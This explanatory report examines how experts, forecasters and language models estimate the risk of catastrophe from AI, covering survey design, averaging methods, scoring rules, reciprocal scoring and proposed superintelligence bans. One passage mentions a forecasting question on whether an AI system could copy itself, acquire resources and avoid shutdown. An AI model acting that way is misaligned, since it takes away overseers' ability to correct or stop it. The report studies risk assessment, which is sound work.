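| Sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Experts on the 2026 panel, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
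| Experts on the 2026 panel, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The panel's experts and superforecasters disagreed less about milder harm, and on that question the superforecasters were more pessimistic. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%.

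The Delphi study seems to imply a much higher risk. Its experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Yet the institute's panel gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 of an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold.

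Overlap may explain part of the difference, because one disaster could count under several headings in the Delphi study. That study also included harms such as false information, whose damage could build up over many small incidents. But people asked about one risk at a time may also give each a reasonable-looking percentage without considering the total.

Other surveys measure attitudes, which are easier to report but cannot replace a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher might favour that because she thinks the risk is 30%, or because she thinks it is 1% and considers that far too high.

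### How the wording changes the answer

A thermometer should give the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Probability questions about AI fail the equivalent test.

Researchers have documented the problem best for questions about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, asking about the full automation of labour instead of "high-level machine intelligence" moved the median date by more than 69 years. The two milestones differ, but high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would seem to make full automation possible.

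The same survey had three versions of its extinction question, which AI Impacts assigned to researchers at random. One version asked about any catastrophe caused by AI advances, and another asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. The first version includes every catastrophe covered by the second, so the second should have received the lower answer. Instead, its median was 10%, against 5% for the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers were inconsistent. Mentioning loss of control may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

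The response scale may matter even more. As part of the tournament project, the researchers tested two ways of asking members of the public about extinction. One group gave the usual percentage. The other first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of almost a million.

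Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% on a percentage scale and one in ten million on another scale. If AI researchers did the same, their median answer of 5% might mean very little. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, gives reasons to doubt that they do. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole percentage would probably choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave figures much higher than 5%, and it would be odd if they had all meant a tiny chance. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the other researchers.

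These are good reasons to think that most researchers who answered 5% did not mean one in a million, but they are weaker evidence that the answers would stay about the same on a different scale. Grace knew of only one experiment that had produced the effect, and its participants were not AI researchers. The next survey's organisers could largely settle this by randomly giving half of the respondents the "1 in X" format.

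A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that existential threats are not their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because a researcher who believes that estimate could still worry more about misinformation if she considers it certain.

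Organisers can also misread their own questions. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, had to be corrected because of how it presented one result. The question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later judge, not to give their own probability of the outcome.

### Who answers

In 2023, 15% of the researchers who received AI Impacts' survey invitation took part. If half of them put the risk at 5% or more, they made up only about 7.5% of everyone who received it. In principle, all the others could have thought the risk was zero.

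Grace argues that this is very unlikely, and her evidence is fairly strong. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and AI Impacts paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people quit in protest over the questions about extinction. The median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so activists can't account for that result.

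Some people refused to take part because of the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he objected to how the survey framed its questions. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned the harm they thought such research might do.

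A bias could also affect everyone the organisers might invite. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which may make it easier for them to believe that AI could end it. They suspect a similar bias among expert forecasters, many of whom belong to communities that worry about existential risk. The opposite bias is also plausible, because researchers whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to think their work is safe. Surveying more AI researchers would not correct either bias.

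Self-selected groups can give much higher estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but they also answered a slightly different question, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and responded more than two years later, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection.

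The tournament had its own selection problem. About half of its experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of its superforecasters. Nobody knows whether the experts who stayed were more worried than those who left.

Selection bias is strongest when people volunteer a figure in public. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a warning about extinction, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, said he personally thought the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. The figure appeared in headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

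*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without stating a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

These figures are personal credences, and they measure different things. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, and a 70% chance over three years is about 33% a year. Irving gave no period, so his figure can't be converted to a yearly one. People inside AI companies may know about unreleased systems or weak safeguards, so the official should ask them what they have seen, which she could check. The percentages add little to that information, except to show that some people with inside knowledge are not reassured.

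### One group, several averages

The method organisers use to combine answers can change the result by as much as the choice of experts. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen:

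odds = p/(1 − p)

To combine *n* estimates, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root to get the combined odds *o*, and converts these to a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*).

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration, for example, gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is about 10.1%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 1.7%. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.0012/0.9988 ≈ 0.0012, and the square root of their product is about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173. The combined risk is therefore about one in ten or one in sixty, depending on the averaging method.

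The table shows what would happen if either group became more extreme.

| Concerned group | Sceptical group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1 in a million | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.12% | 45.1% | 9.4% |

A single extremely confident sceptic can greatly lower the geometric mean while hardly changing the arithmetic mean. One answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from 0% to 100%, and with both extremes present the geometric mean of odds is undefined unless the analyst first changes some of the answers.

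Each method has a sound argument behind it. If the official thinks one of the two groups has the right probability but has no idea which, the rules of probability require her to use the arithmetic mean, as with the two possible risk levels in the discussion of component steps. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both groups see a test result that multiplies their odds by four. Combining their updated estimates with this method gives the same answer as updating the combined estimate, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean.

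The choice therefore depends on why the experts disagree. An extreme answer deserves the influence that the geometric mean gives it if it rests on evidence the other experts have not seen, but not if it comes from overconfidence. For AI catastrophe, neither the experts nor the organisers can say which is the case. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any method of combining forecasts will help, because the forecasters may share the same biases, which averaging would not remove.

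### The answers of 241 language models

Shared errors are an even bigger problem when AI systems answer. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. Each model gave a probability, a 90% range, a main cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a problem before answering.

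The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers was five times as large. Newer models gave more similar estimates than older ones did, but their average estimate was no higher. The models chose losing control of AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

The official has less reason to take these similar answers seriously than if they had come from 241 independent analysts, because developers train language models on much the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers, and then adjust them in similar ways. Of the models' explanations, 18% included references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

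A standard formula shows how little the number of models then matters. If the errors of *n* equally reliable sources have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about two independent ones, and to fewer than ten if the correlation is 0.1. Adding thousands more models would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody can measure ρ here, since that would require knowing the true risk. The narrow spread of the models' answers does not show that they are accurate, because the answers would be equally close if the models had all learned the same mistake.

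Two of Kauk's results suggest that the models are not simply copying published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: a typical model gave 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer barely changed their best estimate but widened their range, mostly upwards. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have begun to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, but says his data are only consistent with this and do not show it. Capable models may also just have memorized the published estimates better. Developers could test this by training a model on text with those estimates removed, then asking it the same question.

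Human experts' forecasts are not fully independent either. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were exactly 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's medians to anchor later forecasts. If someone with no strong evidence of her own reads that experts say 5% and gives the same answer in the next survey, she adds to the apparent agreement without adding information. Language models trained on both surveys then reproduce the figure.

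### Reading the disagreement

Informed people still give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that nobody knows. They read the reasons that the tournament's participants gave and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, with no quantitative model behind it. In a field with good evidence, experts' estimates should converge after months of argument, as astronomers' estimates of an asteroid's path do when new observations arrive. Grace partly agrees, writing that AI researchers' predictions vary so widely that most individuals must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined judgment might still be good.

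The disagreement can also help show which risk estimates a reasonable person might believe. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew the opposing arguments well and had every opportunity to find a decisive error in them, but found none. This suggests that neither 20% nor 0.12% results from an obvious mistake. People also used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Grace points out that the 2023 survey showed this was false, whatever the true risk may be.

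These two readings are compatible. Ignorance explains why the answers are so far apart, and the spread gives a rough idea of how much ignorance there is. But the official should not treat the spread as a confidence interval, because unlike a 95% interval from a good measurement, it has no known chance of containing the truth. Every expert could be too high or too low, especially if they have all relied on the same few arguments. The range also depends on whom the organisers invited, and adding two people with extreme views could widen it.

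The range is still a problem for the company. Suppose the official gives some weight to the tournament's AI experts, whose median was 3%, and the rest to the company's estimate of one in a million. To stay within her limit of one in 100,000, she can give the experts a weight of at most 0.03%, which means she would have to be 99.97% sure that the company was right rather than the experts. If she used the superforecasters' 0.38% instead, she would still have to be about 99.8% sure.

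The comparison is imperfect, because the tournament's forecasters estimated the risk of extinction from any AI system by 2100 and the company is asking about one system. A careful builder might pose much less risk than the industry as a whole. However, the forecasters' figures allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence this century, and the company is proposing to build one.

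## Whether skill at forecasting rare events can be measured

The official might ask which estimators are usually right, given estimates this far apart. Weather forecasters and participants in forecasting tournaments earn reputations by making many predictions and comparing them with what happened. She would need to know whether a good record on other questions is a reason to believe someone's estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

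### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, which *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses to test an AI forecaster:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gives to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, she scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The AI forecaster, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.186.

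The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with a minus sign so that lower is again better. The 70% forecast of rain scores −ln(0.7) = 0.36 if it rains and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if it stays dry.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. But they score rare events very differently, as two forecasts of the same unlikely event show.

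| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

When two forecasts both give a rare event a low probability and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score and the log score reward the lower forecast only slightly. If the event does happen, the Brier score hardly distinguishes the two, while the log score penalizes the lower one severely and gives a forecast of exactly zero an infinite penalty.

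In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range. They explain more accurately in a footnote that proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean. In the earlier example of a risk equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, her best answer is the ordinary average, about 5%. That is also the right figure to use in a decision, so the scoring rule has not led her to exaggerate.

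### The two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument about scoring is a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, but G never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's bias.

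G resembles real forecasters. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided probabilities near 0 or 1. This tendency can persist even when analysts average many people's answers.

The calculation is short enough to redo. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. The forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability *p* is below ε. On each of these, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². F's average advantage over all events is therefore:

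d = ∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

For the log score, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Luck has a much larger effect than either. Even F cannot know which of the events with a 30% chance will happen, so the score for a single event has a variance σ² of about 0.039 under the Brier rule and 0.25 under the log rule. If each forecaster predicts N different events, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(2σ²/N). With a bell-curve approximation, F has a 95% chance of winning when his advantage is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives:

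N = 1.645² × 2σ²/d²

The result is about 2 billion forecasts each under the log score and about 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor worked out how the numbers grow as ε shrinks but left out the constants, so their log figure is about 20 times too low and, on their assumptions, skill is even harder to measure than they thought.

But the assumption that F and G predict different events does most of the work. Suppose a tournament gives both of them the same questions. On 99% of the questions their answers are identical, so good or bad luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the remaining 1% can separate them. The variance of the difference in their scores falls to about ε²/4 for the log rule and ε⁴/3 for the Brier rule, and the formula becomes:

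N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference)/d²

This gives about 108,000 shared questions under the log score and 81,000 under the Brier score. The bell curve is a rough approximation because only about 1,000 of every 100,000 questions concern events with a chance below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. Allowing for the uneven effect of so few events raises the figures to roughly 140,000 and 100,000.

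| What F and G predict | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events (recalculated) | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| The same events, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The last row leaves out the questions on which F and G agree. A large forecasting project could ask that many questions, and G's bias is even easier to detect if the events are much rarer than 1%. If all the true probabilities are near one in a million, a few hundred questions will almost certainly produce no events. By the rule of three, about 300 independent questions with no events are enough to count against someone who always answers 1%.

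A tester can check G's forecasts without knowing the true probabilities, by collecting all the events to which G gave a 1% chance and counting how many happened. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a broader check, in which the share of events that happen over a long sequence should be close to the average forecast. It calls this a minimal test of sanity, because a forecaster who fails it has gone wrong somewhere, but many different sets of forecasts could pass.

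### What a record can show about one in a million

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about forecasters who exaggerate, but the official worries that the company's estimate of one in a million is too low. A large enough forecasting record can expose that kind of mistake. Suppose the company's analysts have given one in a million to 300 other independent events. If the true chance of each was 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one has happened. By the analysts' figures, that chance was only 0.03%, so a single event would badly damage their credibility.

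The analysts' record would not reveal smaller errors. If the true chance of each event were one in 10,000, there would be a 97% chance that none of the 300 happened, and the record would look perfect even though the forecasts were 100 times too low. To rule out an average rate above the official's limit of one in 100,000, the analysts would need about 300,000 events that did not happen, and to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, about three million. By comparison, the 2022 tournament had 172 questions.

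Changing the scoring rule would not solve this problem. Suppose two people forecast 1,000 events, none of which happens, and one answers one in a billion each time while the other answers one in a million. The first person leads by a total of 0.001 points under the log rule and a billionth of a point under the Brier rule.

Researchers could test forecasters on millions of rare events, such as fires in particular houses or failures of particular machines. But they can find that many only where records exist, and a forecaster can score well on such events by looking up how often they happen. Her score would then show that she uses frequencies well, which is little help with superintelligence. This objection is a more specific form of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that skill at predicting elections would not carry over to predicting an alien landing. It still holds after their arithmetic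 is corrected, because it depends on how the test questions differ from the one the official cares about.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

A more basic problem with forecasts for 2100 is that nobody can score them for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for questions that nobody can settle in time, or at all. Organisers put good forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer.

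The idea is that if you expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, your best prediction of its answer is your own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the concept of a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point.

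Other answers can play the same role. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or calculate 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers wins if all three give it, but if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too. This solution assumes that everyone who does the work will arrive at the same answer, but the participants in the 2022 tournament still disagreed about AI risk after months of work.

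Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast oil prices, COVID-19 cases and other quantities for the end of the month. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, a second group (the reciprocal group) prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group a lottery unrelated to accuracy. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also scored the ranges forecasters gave, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

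The experiment supports the method for questions about the next few weeks. However, the superforecasters whose answers the reciprocal group tried to match were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. In a forecast of extinction by 2100, both teams are guessing what other forecasters will say, and no outcome keeps their answers close to the truth.

Their second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies would reduce the total. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was just under 379,000, which was within their stated range. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end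 of September. The policy rankings may still have been good, but the teams' agreement on them did not prevent a large shared error about the number of deaths.

The method also discourages forecasters from using what only they know, because a forecaster gets a better score by ignoring evidence that the other team will not see. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team somebody else will probably find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for confidential information about an unreleased AI system. In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at just 15%.

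The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. This could strengthen the anchoring that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from its published medians, because participants in a later tournament could win by adjusting those medians slightly. The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's research produces an independent estimate centred on the truth. If all of their research is biased in the same direction, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for sharing that bias.

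The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. That would favour the sceptics if people who are good at predicting other forecasters' views are also good at predicting events. The link is plausible for next month's oil price, but nobody has tested it for events decades away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues made the more limited argument that methods like this one would be worth using even if the gains were modest and confined to the next one to five years.

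### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Four asked about AI performance on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

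| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four results and multiplying the ratios gives about 65. The results were not independent, because faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together. If they had been, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If the results amount to a single surprise, the odds are between about 2 and 4 to 1.

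Judging forecasters only on surprises is also unreliable. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that grouping forecasts by what happened can make a worse forecaster look better. Suppose one analyst gives a 90% chance of a financial crash every year and another gives 5%, and a crash happens once in 20 years. The first analyst looks better in the year of the crash, but over all 20 years the first has a Brier score of 0.77 and the second 0.05, where lower is better. Similarly, judging forecasters only on cases where AI did unexpectedly well will favour anyone who expects rapid change.

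The climate questions are a useful comparison because climate technology did not advance rapidly. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

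The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. The test was too weak to show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction, because few of the questions were about AI and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A formula that assumes no change will do well on such questions, and it would also predict that no superintelligence ever causes a catastrophe.

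More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Linking near-term signs to long-run risk

Conditional questions link an event people can check soon to one they cannot. A forecaster estimates the chance of a near-term sign, then the chance of catastrophe with and without it. She combines these into an overall estimate using the rule behind Ord and colleagues' formula.

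For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find signs that would change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each sign was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk. From these forecasts, the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which is high only if a sign is both reasonably likely and persuasive. A value of 0% means the answer would not change the estimate at all, and 100% means it would be as informative as knowing whether AI causes extinction by 2100.

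The highest score in the comparison was 6.3%, for a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectively. A question about AI systems taking away many people's rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. A popular question on a forecasting site about whether machines would match human intelligence scored only 0.14%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The ranking could easily change because there were only eight forecasters, but even the best questions would leave most of their uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

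In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the gap between the two groups would narrow by about one percentage point once they learned whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group had found by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. They may have expected their peers to have good reasons, but relying on peers in this way could also allow a convention to persist.

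The official could test the company with the consistency check from Hickman's power-grid example. She could ask it to list observations that would raise its estimate of catastrophe from one in a million to 1%. To be consistent, it would have to give each observation a chance of at most one in 10,000. If one occurred, she would have strong evidence that the company's view of the system was wrong, without waiting for a catastrophe. If none occurred, she would have learned very little. The company could avoid the test by insisting that nothing short of disaster would raise its estimate that much, though she might reasonably hold that answer against it.

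She could check only the company's forecast of the sign, and the link from the sign to catastrophe would still be a judgment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve from 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would test the forecasters' consistency, but people can update consistently from a mistaken view.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public version of the exercise, invites people to answer the extinction question and four pairs of conditional questions, in a series that runs until July 2100. If AI has reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by then, probably nobody will calculate the scores. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore give the extinction question a probability as close to zero as the site allows, whatever she believes.

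Conditional questions can also mislead people who use them to compare policies. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who expects a government to require masks only if a pandemic gets very bad. She may predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. Similarly, governments might permit superintelligence only if safety research had gone unusually well. Forecasts of catastrophe "if governments permit it" would then be lower than the risk of permitting it today. An official deciding whether to permit it would have to ask what would happen if she gave permission now, with everything else unchanged.

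### Accountability for a single event

Hickman replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stating probabilities puts people's reputations at stake, even when the event is unique. She wants forecasters to record what they expect from AI in the near term, so that others can see who is consistently wrong. She also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own, writing in their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. She asks how large that increase would be, and what range of risk estimates they want policies to suit.

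Forecasters are easier to hold to account when they give numbers. Someone who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold has to explain the result, while someone who called it "unlikely" could shrug it off. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones, but they add that the wording of the question has to capture something important. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

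Holding forecasters accountable this way can discredit those whose views of AI keep proving wrong, and it can expose inconsistent estimates. It cannot show that a forecaster who passes these tests is right about the final step from a dangerous system to a catastrophe. Hickman says the details of people's extinction estimates matter less than identifying warning signs and scenarios to avoid, and her argument is strongest for that final step. But the official still has to judge an estimate against a numerical limit.

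The outcome would hardly help anyone judge a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives one in a million. If there is no catastrophe, the first person will have given a 90% chance to what happened and the second almost 100%, so seventy years of evidence would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first by 100,000 to 1, but there might be nobody left to compare them.

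## Deciding whether to permit a system when the number cannot be checked

The official still has to approve or reject the company's application, even though nobody can check its estimate. She should decide how much risk is acceptable before she sees the company's figure, because otherwise she could choose a limit to fit it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a standard sequence that follows the same order, in which organisations decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse any particular risk.

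### Three proposed bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported developing it. The institute lists more than 71,000 signatures.

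Neither condition includes a number. The official could add one to the first, for instance by requiring 95% of AI researchers in a survey to put the risk below her limit. Researchers are far from such agreement, since the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. Agreement would be good evidence only if it came from something researchers had learned. The physicists who assessed the RHIC collider agreed because they had a well-tested theory, but AI researchers might agree just by repeating one another's estimates.

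A vote or a long public debate might show that people are willing to accept the risk, which even a perfectly accurate risk estimate could not. But public support in one country would not show that people elsewhere accept it, and a superintelligence could kill them too.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no numerical limit on risk and no condition for lifting the ban. Under such a law, the company would have to persuade Congress to change the law, however much it improved its safety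 argument. The summary's definition of superintelligence also covers AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this punishes developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. The first precursor on the bill's list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw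 systems the leading companies have now.

That is a strong objection to this list, but a narrower list could still be useful. Inspectors can test whether a system automates research or hacks into computers, but not whether it has a one in a million chance of ending humanity. They would still have to judge how likely each trait is to lead to a catastrophe, and the words "could lead to" set no minimum probability.

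The most detailed of the three texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train an AI system using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is four times the proposed limit.

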